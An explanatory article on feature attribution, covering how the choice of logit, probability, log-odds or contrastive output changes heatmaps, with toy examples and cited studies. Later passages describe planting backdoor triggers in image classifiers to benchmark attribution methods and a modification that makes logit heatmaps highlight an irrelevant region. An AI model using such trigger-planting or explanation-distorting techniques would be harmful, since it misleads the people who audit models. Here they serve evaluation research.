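# Choosing which model output to explain: single scores, whole output vectors and contrastive questions

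## What does an attribution explain, and why must it be a single number?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining what a machine-learning model does with one input. An attribution method gives every feature of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each word of a sentence, a score for its contribution to the model's output. For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap the size of the picture. The methods can also score units inside the model.

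An image classifier produces a number for every class it can choose from, and a language model produces one for every token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. An attribution method divides up a single number, so someone has to choose which number, or which combination of numbers, the heatmap explains. The chosen number is usually called the quantity of interest. It can be the score of the class "cat", the gap between the scores of "cat" and "dog", or some summary of all the scores. Two people can run the same method on the same photograph and get different heatmaps because they chose different quantities, without either having made a mistake.

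### A classifier with three outputs

Mathematically, a classifier is a function that takes n numbers, the features x₁ to xₙ, and returns C numbers, one per class. The last layer of a neural network gives each class a raw score, its logit, written y. Logits can be negative and have no fixed scale. The softmax function turns them into probabilities p, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

p_c = exp(y_c) / Σₖ exp(yₖ)

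A classifier small enough to work by hand can show why the choice of output matters. It has three features, fur, ears and snout, which all equal 1 in the example picture. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features, with no constant term.

| Class | Weight on fur | Weight on ears | Weight on snout | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3 | 0.705 |
| dog | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.259 |
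| bus | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.035 |

The gradient of a number is the list of its derivatives with respect to the features. Each derivative measures how fast the number changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. In this linear classifier, the gradient of the cat logit is the cat row of weights for every input. A deep network has no fixed weight for each feature, but near any one input it usually behaves much like a linear model whose weights are the gradient at that input.

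### How the common methods divide a score

Practitioners regularly debug linear models by multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes the gradient as the natural analogue of those coefficients for a deep network. Multiplying each derivative by its feature's value is called gradient × input. For the cat logit it gives (2, 1.5, −0.5), so fur ranks first, ears rank second, and snout counts slightly against cat.

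Those three scores add up to 3, which is the cat logit. This property, called completeness, means that the attributions sum to the number being explained, or to its change from a baseline. A baseline is a reference input, such as an all-black image, that stands for the absence of the features. Gradient × input has this property here because the classifier is linear and has no constant term, but it doesn't in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but it is flat after x = 1, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and gradient × input gives the feature a score of zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a smoother example, 1 − exp(−5x). That function rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but gradient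 × input at x = 1 is 0.034.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the number being explained. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. In the ReLU case, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is one half. Multiplied by the distance of 2, the feature's attribution is 1, which is the whole change in F.

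Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the value of one output unit and passes it back through the network a layer at a time. It divides each unit's share among the units below in proportion to what they fed into it, keeping the total the same from layer to layer. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes a common variant that adds a small term to the denominator, which absorbs some of the total when the contributions are weak or contradictory. In the toy classifier, the cat logit received 2 from fur, 1.5 from ears and −0.5 from snout, so LRP without the extra term returns those amounts. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gives the same three numbers.

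Grad-CAM works on convolutional image networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of small feature maps, each a grid showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of a class's score over each map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted maps, and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse heatmap whose values need not add up to the class's score.

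All four methods start from one number. In Nielsen and colleagues' notation, the network has N inputs and C outputs, but the attribution map Aᶜ has only N entries, and its superscript marks the one class it explains. They allow that class's score to be either a logit or a softmax probability, and this choice also has consequences.

### Why many outputs force a choice

The Jacobian, J, is a C × n table of the derivatives of every output with respect to every input, with a row for each of the C classes and a column for each of the n features. A heatmap has only n entries. For 1,000 classes and a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, J holds ten million derivatives, while a heatmap holds ten thousand scores. Printing each row as a separate heatmap would lose nothing, but readers would have to combine the thousand maps by eye. Any rule that reduces J to a single map gives each row some weight,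 and the weights determine what the map explains.

The chain rule makes this exact. Suppose the quantity of interest is a differentiable function g of the logits, so that q(x) = g(y(x)). Then

∂q/∂xᵢ = Σ_c (∂g/∂y_c) × (∂y_c/∂xᵢ)

The second factor in each term is an entry of J. The first measures how strongly q responds to a logit, and it depends on the features only through the logits. If v = ∇g(y) is the vector of these C first factors, the whole gradient is vᵀJ, a weighted sum of the rows of J. The choice of quantity affects the calculation only through v.

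For the cat logit, v = (1, 0, 0), which selects only the cat row. At any given input, every other differentiable quantity, whether it compares two classes or summarises the whole output, corresponds to a different v.

In the toy classifier, J is the table of weights, and the cat and dog rows both have a 2 under fur. The attribution for the cat logit correctly ranks fur first, because fur adds more to that logit than anything else does. But fur adds exactly as much to the dog logit, so it doesn't explain why the classifier chose "cat" over "dog". A reader can't tell this from the heatmap, because the dog row has a weight of zero in v.

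Deep-learning software uses the same arithmetic. It computes gradients by automatic differentiation, mostly in reverse mode, of which the backpropagation used in training is a special case. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2022) explain in *Gradients without Backpropagation* that the user supplies a vector v, and one forward and one backward run return vᵀJ without constructing J. Recovering the full Jacobian takes C such repetitions, each using a v with a 1 in a different position and 0 elsewhere, and each yielding one row.

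According to *A Review of automatic differentiation and its efficient implementation* (2018), evaluating a function together with one such product takes at most four times as many operations as evaluating the function alone. Baydin and colleagues report that in practice it typically takes five to ten times as long, but warn that this depends heavily on the program. Either way, the computation needed for one heatmap does not depend much on the number of classes, while the computation needed for the whole Jacobian grows in proportion to it.

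Software for explaining models usually works with single numbers because it uses methods developed for training. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a survey, links the dominance of reverse-mode differentiation to the fact that machine learning mostly needs the gradient of one scalar objective with respect to a very large number of parameters. For vector outputs, the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) defines a new scalar function from the outputs and a supplied vector v, then applies reverse mode to that function. PyTorch, a widely used library, raises an error when asked for the gradient of a vector without v. Programmers often avoid the error by summing the outputs first, which amounts to choosing a v whose entries are all 1.

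The equivalence between a quantity of interest g and a vector v holds at one input at a time. If g is a weighted sum of logits, v is the same at every input. Sundararajan and colleagues, citing a 2004 theorem of Friedman's, list linearity among the properties of integrated gradients, which means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two functions are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Someone who has already computed a map for each class can therefore get the map for any weighted sum of logits by taking the same weighted sum of those maps, without running the model again. If g is a nonlinear function of the logits, such as a softmax probability, v changes along the path from the baseline to the input, and the class maps can no longer be combined this way.

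### Where the "quantity of interest" comes from

The term comes from research on automated decisions about people. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), wanted to measure how much an input such as gender or income affects what a decision system does, with no access to the system's insides. They define a quantity of interest Q as a function that takes the random inputs to the system and returns a real number describing how the system behaves on them. The influence of input i on Q is then

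Q(X) − Q(X with input i replaced by an independent random draw)

The running example is a moving company that screens job applicants by software. Gender and the ability to lift heavy weights are correlated among the applicants, so correlation alone can't show which of the two the software relies on. An analyst who cares about how women fare sets Q to the share of women the software approves, which is 20%. Replacing each woman's recorded gender with a random value doesn't change that share, but replacing her lifting ability with a random value raises women's hiring by 20%. Lifting ability therefore influences this Q, and gender doesn't.

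The same system gives different answers for a different Q. Datta and colleagues consider the decision about one individual, the approval rate in a group, and the gap in approval rates between a group and everyone else. For the gap, they considered a ratio, as is familiar from US discrimination law, but chose a difference because ratios become unstable when few people are approved. When Q is the decision one person received, an input's influence is the probability that randomising it would flip that decision. None of these calculations needs a gradient, so Q can be a hard yes or no, which gradient methods can't use because its derivative is zero almost everywhere.

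Two years later Datta and Sen carried the idea over to neural networks. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, replace the randomised input with a derivative and let the user set three things. One is the quantity of interest f, now any continuous and differentiable function from the input to a real number. Another is the distribution of interest P, which fixes the inputs the explanation is meant to cover. The last is the slice, a cut through the network at some layer. The part below the cut, h, computes the activations z = h(x), and the part above it, written u here, computes the quantity from them, so that f(x) = u(h(x)). Their Definition 1 gives the influence of unit j at the cut as

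χⱼ(f, P) = ∫ ∂u/∂zⱼ |_{z = h(x)} P(x) dx

The attribution to unit j in the chosen layer is the derivative of the quantity of interest with respect to that unit, evaluated at the layer's activations for each input and averaged over the distribution. If f is a function of the logits, this is again vᵀJ, where J is now the Jacobian of the outputs with respect to the chosen layer rather than the input.

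Familiar methods correspond to particular settings of the three parameters. If the cut is at the input and P contains a single image, the result is the plain gradient. If P is instead uniform over the line from a baseline to the image, the result is close to integrated gradients, without the final multiplication by distance. If P covers all images of cats, the measure identifies what the network relies on for cats in general. The user's choice of f determines whether the explanation concerns the score for "cat" or the difference between the scores for "cat" and "dog", which Leino and colleagues treat as separate questions.

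Leino and colleagues tested the measure on VGG16, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. For each of five randomly chosen classes, they took the class's own output as the quantity of interest, ranked the 4,096 units of one late layer by influence, and switched off all but the units with the most positive and most negative values. The trimmed network often recognised the class better than the full one. Recall, the share of a class's images that the network labels correctly, rose from 0.14 to 0.71 for chainsaws and from 0.65 to 0.95 for pelicans, with no false positives. When they chose units by how active they were instead, recall was 0.21 for chainsaws and 0.79 for pelicans. They picked the number of units to keep by searching for the best recall, which probably inflates both sets of figures, but the gap between them is evidence that the derivative of a chosen output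 can identify units that activity alone does not.

Influence in this sense differs from attribution. For a linear model, the influence of a feature is its coefficient, whereas gradient × input multiplies the coefficient by the feature's value. (The two are equal when every feature equals 1, as in the toy classifier.) Influences therefore don't have to add up to anything, which critics have counted against the measure. Leino and colleagues reply that sensitivity and credit are different things, and that even in the theory of voting power, where the task is to divide credit, some respectable indices violate completeness. They suspect that both kinds of measure are useful. Both require a quantity of interest, because sensitivity and credit must each be measured with respect to a single number.

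Methods that delete features require the same choice. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 published methods differ in how they remove features, how they summarise the effects, and what they call the "model behaviour" under study. This behaviour is a function that assigns a real number to every subset of the features, namely the number observed when the model has only that subset. Covert and colleagues report that methods for classifiers with several classes often use the single output for the class of interest. LossSHAP instead uses the prediction error against the true label, so a feature gets credit for making the prediction more correct, even if that means lowering it. L2X compares the prediction from a few features with the full prediction, which can involve every class at once. Covert and colleagues also note that many earlier papers had examined how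 to remove features, but only a few had explicitly considered which behaviour to explain.

Some models have no obvious default scalar to explain. An encoder turns an image into a long vector whose individual entries have no known meaning, so there is no cat logit to choose. In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) note that attribution methods need a scalar and that model outputs usually aren't one, so they construct one for encoders. They take the image's average similarity to a set of reference images and subtract its average similarity to a contrasting set. They then kept the encoder and the attribution method fixed and changed only the scalar. On a network for bone X-rays, using integrated gradients, they masked the highest-scoring pixels first and tracked the predicted probability of the reference images' class. A lower average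 probability means the map had found pixels that matter. The average was 0.513 when the scalar was similarity to the image's own representation and 0.330 with theirs. This measure favours a scalar built around the reference class, so the result is weak evidence that theirs is better in general, but it does show how much a heatmap can change when only the scalar changes.

Lin and colleagues' formula for an ordinary classifier uses the probability of the class predicted for the original input, and that class stays fixed as features are removed. Fixing the class matters in the toy classifier, where setting ears to 0 changes the logits from (3, 2, 0) to (1.5, 2.5, −0.5) and exactly swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "dog". The cat logit drops by 1.5, but the highest logit drops by only 0.5 because "dog" now has the highest logit. Removing each feature in turn gives a map of (2, 1.5, −0.5) for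 the cat logit and (2, 0.5, −0.5) for the highest logit. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both used the same scalar output, which these two maps did not.

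## For one class, should the number be the logit, the probability or the log-probability?

An explanation of a single class, such as an answer to "why cat?", can target the class's logit, its probability or its log-probability, which the usual training loss uses. The choice matters because changing a feature usually changes the other classes' logits too, and the probability depends on all of them. If the other logits stayed fixed, all three numbers would rise and fall together, and choosing among them would be like choosing units.

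### Two early choices

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, chose the probability. They take the gradient of the probability that the label is not the class the classifier assigned, so a positive entry means that increasing that feature makes the assigned class less likely. With two classes, they use the gradient of the probability of the positive class.

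They wanted the vector to show which changes would move an input towards a different label, but a classifier's raw score can mislead on this. Their example is a support vector machine, whose score can't be read directly as a probability. It has one feature and two clusters of training examples, one per class. Beyond the outermost examples, the score falls back towards zero, so its slope points towards the wrong class. For such classifiers, they fitted a second model that imitates the first and outputs probabilities, then differentiated the second model.

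In one test they trained a classifier to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other iris species, merged into a single class. The explanations for the merged class depended on the species: *Iris setosa* had smaller petals than *versicolor*, and *Iris virginica* had larger ones.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman chose the logit in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early and influential paper on gradient heatmaps for image networks. One of their techniques starts from a blank image and alters it to maximise the output for a class. They used the logit here because an optimiser can raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes, and they wanted the image to concentrate on the chosen class. They tried maximising the probability too, but found the resulting images less distinct. Their heatmaps also use the logit.

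The reason for both choices is that softmax counts evidence against the other classes as evidence for the target. Baehrens and colleagues wanted an explanation to include that evidence, while Simonyan and colleagues wanted to exclude it.

### What the gradient of a probability contains

Let t be the target and s any other class. Differentiating softmax gives

∂p_t/∂y_t = p_t(1 − p_t)  and  ∂p_t/∂y_s = −p_t p_s

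These derivatives are the entries of v, the vector of weights on the logits' gradients, so the gradient of p_t with respect to the input is

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t)∇y_t − p_t Σ_{s≠t} p_s ∇y_s

Taking p_t(1 − p_t) out as a common factor leaves

∇p_t = p_t(1 − p_t) [∇y_t − Σ_{s≠t} α_s ∇y_s], where α_s = p_s/(1 − p_t)

The weights α_s add up to 1, because the other classes share a total probability of 1 − p_t. Each α_s is the probability the classifier would give class s if we ruled out the target. The bracket is therefore the target's gradient minus a weighted average of the other classes' gradients, in which likely alternatives count for more. This is the weighted contrast, which Wang and Wang proposed in 2022 as an explanation in its own right for image classifiers.

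The gradient of log p_t is ∇p_t divided by p_t, so it has the same bracket with the factor 1 − p_t. A third option is the log-odds, log(p_t/(1 − p_t)), whose gradient is ∇p_t divided by p_t(1 − p_t). That leaves the bracket alone, with a factor of 1. The log-odds can also be written directly in terms of the logits:

log(p_t/(1 − p_t)) = y_t − log Σ_{s≠t} exp(y_s)

At any one input, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds therefore differ only in length, so their heatmaps look the same once software has rescaled them for display. Each contrasts the target with all the other classes, even though the question was about only one class.

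In the toy classifier, with cat as the target, the weights are 0.881 for dog and 0.119 for bus. The bracket for fur is

2 − (0.881 × 2 + 0.119 × (−1)) = 0.36

The same calculation gives 1.88 for ears and −1.00 for snout. Fur had the highest attribution for the cat logit, but ears now have a much higher attribution than fur. Fur raises the cat and dog logits equally, so it makes "cat" more probable only by making "bus" less probable.

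Along an integrated-gradients path, the three quantities differ in more than scale. The factors p_t(1 − p_t) and 1 − p_t change along the path, so each quantity emphasizes the path's stages differently. The weights α_s also change. With an all-zero baseline, the toy classifier starts by giving every class a probability of one third, so the weight of bus in the contrast falls from one half at the start of the path to 12% at the end.

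| Quantity of interest | Value for the example picture | Gradient × input (fur, ears, snout) | Integrated gradients (fur, ears, snout) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 3 | (2, 1.5, −0.5) | (2, 1.5, −0.5) |
| Cat probability | 0.705 | (0.07, 0.39, −0.21) | (0.20, 0.41, −0.24) |
| Cat log-probability | −0.35 | (0.11, 0.55, −0.29) | (0.43, 0.78, −0.46) |
| Cat log-odds | 0.87 | (0.36, 1.88, −1.00) | (0.85, 1.72, −1.00) |

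Under gradient × input, fur scores 19% as much as ears whether we explain the probability, the log-probability or the log-odds. Under integrated gradients, the figures are 50%, 55% and 49%, respectively. In this example, the choice among the three quantities matters less than the switch to integrated gradients, whose path passes through inputs where "bus" still has a substantial probability.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves the corresponding identity for Grad-CAM. If E_c is the Grad-CAM heatmap for the logit of class c, before the step that discards negative values, then the heatmap for the probability of class c is

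p_c Σ_{k≠c} p_k (E_c − E_k)

This is the same weighted contrast, applied to heatmaps instead of gradients. The proof works because Grad-CAM averages gradients and averaging is linear, so it also applies to other methods in the family that process gradients linearly. It doesn't apply once the heatmaps' negative values have been discarded, so subtracting those heatmaps from one another can't recover the probability's heatmap.

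Cai illustrates the effect with a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. Grad-CAM on the "tiger cat" logit of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, highlights both animals, while Grad-CAM on the probability highlights only the cat. The identity explains the difference, because subtracting the boxer's heatmap removes the regions that support "boxer".

### The case against raw logits

Adding the same function of the input, h(x), to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged for every input. Each exp(y_c) is multiplied by exp(h(x)), which cancels between the numerator and denominator. But the gradient of every logit gains ∇h, and so does any explanation built on a single logit.

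Adding 4 × snout to every logit of the toy classifier changes the logits from (3, 2, 0) to (7, 6, 4) but leaves the probabilities at 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The attribution for the cat logit changes from (2, 1.5, −0.5) to (2, 1.5, 3.5), so snout goes from counting slightly against "cat" to being the strongest evidence for it, even though all the classifier's predictions are unchanged.

The shift changes the gradient of a quantity of interest by ∇h multiplied by the sum of the weights in v, so it has no effect if the weights sum to zero. For a single logit, the weights sum to 1. For the log-odds, the weights are 1 for the target and −α_s for the other classes, and together these sum to zero. The weights also sum to zero for the probability, the log-probability and the difference between two logits.

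Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, describe a further consequence. Suppose one feature raises every logit at rate K₁ and another raises every logit at rate K₂. Neither affects any probability, but a heatmap for a logit scores them K₁ and K₂. Training could produce two models that behave identically near some input, with K₁ much larger than K₂ in one and much smaller in the other. Their heatmaps would then rank the two irrelevant features in opposite orders.

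Lerma and Lucas built such a model in a companion paper, *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023). They started with VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG16. The units of its last pooling layer form a grid over the image. They summed the activations at the top-left position of that grid, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. This required no retraining and left the probabilities unchanged. In their examples, Grad-CAM on the logit of "soccer ball", "maze" or a dog class now highlighted the top-left corner of the picture, while Grad-CAM on the probability gave the same heatmaps as before.

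A few pictures are enough to show the effect because the algebra guarantees it, but they don't show how often ordinary training produces a large shared term. The derivative of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is p_c − 1 with respect to the correct class's logit and p_c with respect to each of the others. These derivatives add up to zero, so changing only the term that all the logits share doesn't change the loss. Lerma and Lucas conclude that further training wouldn't undo their alteration.

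The same fact suggests that the problem is milder in many ordinary classifiers. If the last layer has one weight vector per class and is trained by plain gradient descent, its updates sum to zero across the classes. The average weight vector therefore keeps its random initial value, which is usually near zero when there are many classes. This argument doesn't hold exactly for every optimiser, and it doesn't cover models such as GPT-2, which use the same weights to represent input tokens and to score output tokens.

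Single-logit gradients often look sensible even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret address this puzzle in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2021). They show that the logits of a softmax classifier can also serve as an implicit model of the data, in which the logit for "cat" is, up to a constant, the log of how probable a picture is among pictures of cats. Its gradient then shows what would make the picture more typical of cats, which is different from what makes the classifier choose "cat". In the toy example, adding 4 × snout makes snouts more typical of every class without changing the choice between classes.

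They hypothesized that logit gradients look sensible to the extent that this implicit model resembles the real distribution of images. Gradient explanations improved when they trained networks to bring the two closer together, and got worse when they trained networks to drive them apart. If they are right, a clear heatmap for a logit is not evidence that the heatmap shows how the classifier tells the classes apart.

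### Removing the shared part

The simplest fix is to subtract the average logit over all classes. The weights in v are then 1 − 1/C for the target class and −1/C for every other class, so they sum to zero. In the toy classifier, the average row of weights is (1, 0.5, 0.17), so the attribution for the mean-centred cat logit is (1, 1, −0.67). Adding 4 × snout to every logit doesn't change this attribution, because the average rises by the same amount.

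DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline, includes this step. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje recommend explaining the logits, then subtracting from each feature's contribution to a class its mean contribution over all the classes. They justify this by noting that adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Lerma and Lucas expect their own argument to extend to DeepLIFT and LRP. It does apply to the raw contributions, but subtracting the mean would cancel the term they added.

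Centring also matters for methods that satisfy completeness, because they divide up the whole logit, including the shared part. Suppose a language model gives its highest-scoring token a logit of −98 when the average over the vocabulary is −105. Attributions for the raw logit must add up to −98, while those for the mean-centred logit add up to 7, the token's lead over the average.

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses the centred version to trace predictions through language models. A language model computes a token's logit by comparing its final internal vector with a stored vector for that token. Chen and colleagues first subtract the average stored vector over the vocabulary from each stored vector. They explain that the credit given to a part of the model then measures how much that part raises the token's probability rather than its raw logit, since adding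 the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

That is a good approximation in many cases, but the two can have opposite signs. Suppose the toy classifier had a fourth feature, currently zero, with weights of 1 for cat, 2 for dog and −3 for bus. The average weight is zero, so the mean-centred cat logit rises by 1 for each unit increase in the feature. The weighted contrast is 1 − (0.881 × 2 − 0.119 × 3) = −0.40, so the probability of "cat" falls as the feature increases from zero. The signs differ because the feature raises the cat logit relative to the average logit but lowers it relative to the dog logit. In a language model, the average includes tens of thousands of tokens that had almost no chance of being chosen.

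The mean-centred logit has the advantage that, unlike the weighted contrast, it is a fixed weighted sum of logits, so its integrated-gradients heatmap can be calculated directly from the heatmaps for the separate classes.

### The case against probabilities

Probabilities have a different weakness, called saturation. When p_t is close to 1, the factor p_t(1 − p_t) is close to zero, so the whole gradient shrinks. Baehrens and colleagues noted that their explanation vector becomes zero wherever the probability is flat. They considered their method a good match for Gaussian process classifiers, whose probabilities are rarely completely flat.

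Multiplying every weight in the toy classifier by ten changes the logits to (30, 20, 0) and raises the probability of "cat" to 0.99995. The weighted contrast is now almost exactly (0, 20, −10), because "dog" holds nearly all the remaining probability. The gradient of the probability shrinks to about (0, 0.0009, −0.0005) despite the larger weights, because the classifier is more confident.

Small gradients alone don't ruin a single heatmap, because rescaling would restore its contrast. They do matter when comparing attributions across inputs, since the most confidently classified inputs get the lowest scores. Rounding can also destroy the information that rescaling would need. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl, a kind of salamander, that ResNet-18 classifies correctly with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. Grad-CAM highlights the animal when applied to the logit but not when applied to the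 probability. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use can't distinguish that probability from 1, so a program computes 1 − p_t as exactly zero and the target's own gradient drops out of the sum.

The log-probability still saturates, because its gradient also has the factor 1 − p_t. The log-odds gradient has a factor of 1 instead, and a program can compute the log-odds from the logits without computing the probability. At a single input, the log-odds therefore avoid both saturation and the shared shift. But when the classifier is very confident, the log-odds can in effect compare the class with only one runner-up, as they did with "dog" here.

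Cai proposes a different compromise, called ReST, which adds the logit and the log-probability. Its Grad-CAM heatmap is

E_c + Σ_{k≠c} p_k (E_c − E_k)

When the classifier is nearly certain, the second term vanishes, leaving the logit's heatmap. In Cai's examples, this version highlights the axolotl and does not highlight the boxer when the target is "tiger cat". However, ReST's weights on the logits add up to 1, as they do for a single logit, so a shared shift distorts ReST's attribution just as much. In the toy classifier, that attribution is (2.11, 2.05, −0.79), with fur still ranked first.

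Path methods mostly avoid vanishing gradients because they start from a baseline where the classifier usually gives no class a high probability. In the enlarged toy classifier, integrated gradients for the probability would still distribute 0.667, the rise from one third to nearly 1. But the probability's upper limit causes a subtler problem, which Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate with an output that is the sigmoid of x₁ + x₂. (The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.) With a baseline of zero, the output starts at 0.5. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the output is almost 1, and x₁ receives the whole increase of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost 1, but each receives 0.25, so x₁'s score halves even though x₁ has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend explaining the number that goes into the sigmoid.

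### Matching the number to the method

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, partly because of how they relate to the training loss. For a correctly classified input, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is −∇p_t/p_t, so a feature affects the loss only through one probability. Expressing the same effect in terms of logits requires the gradients of all the logits. They regard the probabilities as the network's intended output and the logits as an intermediate step, because the loss compares probabilities with the correct answers.

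They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients. They think Grad-CAM and some of its relatives "may do better" with logits, while integrated gradients and RSI Grad-CAM, a path-based version of Grad-CAM, may give more robust results with probabilities. They even say that integrated gradients has to use probabilities, because otherwise two networks with identical outputs could receive different attributions. That objection applies to single logits but not to the mean-centred logit, which is also the same for two networks with identical probabilities.

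In what they call preliminary tests, they also tried the log-probability and found few noticeable differences from the probability. In their printed example, the difference is barely visible for Grad-CAM but visible for RSI Grad-CAM. The derivation above predicts this pattern, because Grad-CAM uses the gradient at one input, where the gradients of the probability and log-probability differ only in scale, while RSI Grad-CAM combines gradients from many inputs.

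### A test with planted evidence

These recommendations rest on algebra and a few pictures, and testing them properly requires a model whose predictions have a known correct explanation. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, create such models by planting a backdoor. They stamp a trigger pattern on some of the training images and relabel those images as a class they choose. After training, the network assigns nearly any image with the trigger to that class. The trigger caused the prediction, so a good heatmap should highlight it.

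With a half-transparent trigger, the backdoored networks assigned 100% of the stamped test images to the chosen class on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. On ImageNet they assigned 99.8%. Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, from 94.3% to 92.8% on CIFAR-10, from 97.3% to 97.0% on GTSRB and from 72.4% to 71.7% on ImageNet.

Yang and colleagues score a heatmap by replacing its highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean image. If those pixels cover the trigger, this erases it, and the network should stop predicting the planted class. The attack success rate is the share of images for which the network still predicts that class, so lower is better. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger that the highest-ranked pixels cover. Most deletion tests replace pixels with black or noise, which creates images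 unlike any the network has seen. This test mostly avoids that problem because it restores parts of a real photograph.

They compared logits with probabilities for nine attribution methods, replacing as many pixels as the trigger occupies. The methods based on Grad-CAM tended to do better with probabilities, and the path methods, including integrated gradients, did better with logits. Lerma and Lucas recommend the opposite for both groups. Plain gradient methods sometimes did better with one and sometimes with the other, although explaining logits helped both them and the path methods locate the trigger.

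Part of the disagreement may come from the test's design. A stamped photograph still shows its original object, such as a dog, which supports a rival class. Explaining the probability subtracts the heatmap for that class, which should help Grad-CAM separate the trigger from the dog. The shared shift, Lerma and Lucas's main reason for preferring probabilities with path methods, matters little if the trained networks have only a small shared term. The trigger also supports only one class, so the benchmark can't show how well a method handles features like fur, which support the target and its closest rival equally.

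The gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues attribute this to softmax spreading probability over more classes, but that explanation is uncertain because the three datasets also differ in image size and subject. In the weighted contrast formula, the number of classes matters only through how the remaining probability is distributed, and a thousand-class network can still put most of it on one other class.

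For their later comparisons, they used probabilities for the Grad-CAM family and logits for the rest, although the paper's appendix contradicts this by listing probabilities for the path methods. They compared this setup with the contrastive output proposed by Wang and Wang, which doesn't require a separate choice for each kind of method. The contrastive output did about as well for the path methods and for FullGrad, which they group with Grad-CAM. According to the main text, it did worse for Grad-CAM and the plain gradient methods, but the paper's summary lists the Grad-CAM family among its successes.

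The result for Grad-CAM is puzzling if the contrastive output was the weighted contrast. Yang and colleagues removed the step that discards negative values, and without it Grad-CAM must rank the pixels identically for the weighted contrast and the probability. A gap between them would have to come from another form of contrast or from rounding. Rounding is a real possibility for networks that are almost certain of the planted class.

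## How is "why this class rather than that one?" turned into a gradient computation?

The log-odds compare a class with all the others at once, but people who ask for an explanation often have one alternative in mind. A user who expected "dog" wants to know why the classifier answered "cat" instead. Philosophers call the alternative, here "dog", the foil. The question becomes a gradient computation by taking the gradient of the target's logit minus the foil's, though several common ways of processing heatmaps spoil the result.

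### Why-questions and their foils

In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, so for him a theory of explanation has to start from what is being asked. A question's presuppositions are the things that all its direct answers imply, and a reply that denies one of them is a correction. Miller (2021), in *Contrastive explanation*, gives van Fraassen's full form of a why-question as "why P, in contrast to the other members of X?", where P is the topic and X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives. The person asking assumes that P is true and that the other members of X are false.

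Changing the alternatives in a "why" question can change the answer. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton gives the example of a famine in India. Drought may explain why the famine struck this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to stock food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Lipton's rule is that an explanation of "why P rather than Q?" must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case of Q. For example, an invitation from Monash University explains why the philosopher David Lewis went there in 1979 rather than to Oxford only if Oxford didn't also invite him.

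Miller builds his account of explanation in AI on Lipton's 1990 statement of this rule, known as the difference condition. His example is a program that correctly labels a picture of a crow. The crow's beak, feathers, wings and feet are all good reasons for the label, but poor reasons for choosing "crow" over "magpie", because magpies have them too. A good answer would mention the magpie's white colouring.

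The philosopher Dennis Temple thought such questions needed no special theory, since "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?" Lipton replied that Temple's version requires too much, namely a full explanation of P and another of not-Q. Miller illustrates Lipton's point with a system that classifies insects and spiders by their features. Someone who knows only that the animal in a picture has four wings can explain why the system chose "bee" rather than "fly", because a fly has two, but couldn't give all the causes of either result.

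### The logit difference

Let a be the target and b the foil. Their softmax probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels when we divide one by the other:

p_a / p_b = exp(y_a) / exp(y_b), so y_a − y_b = log(p_a / p_b)

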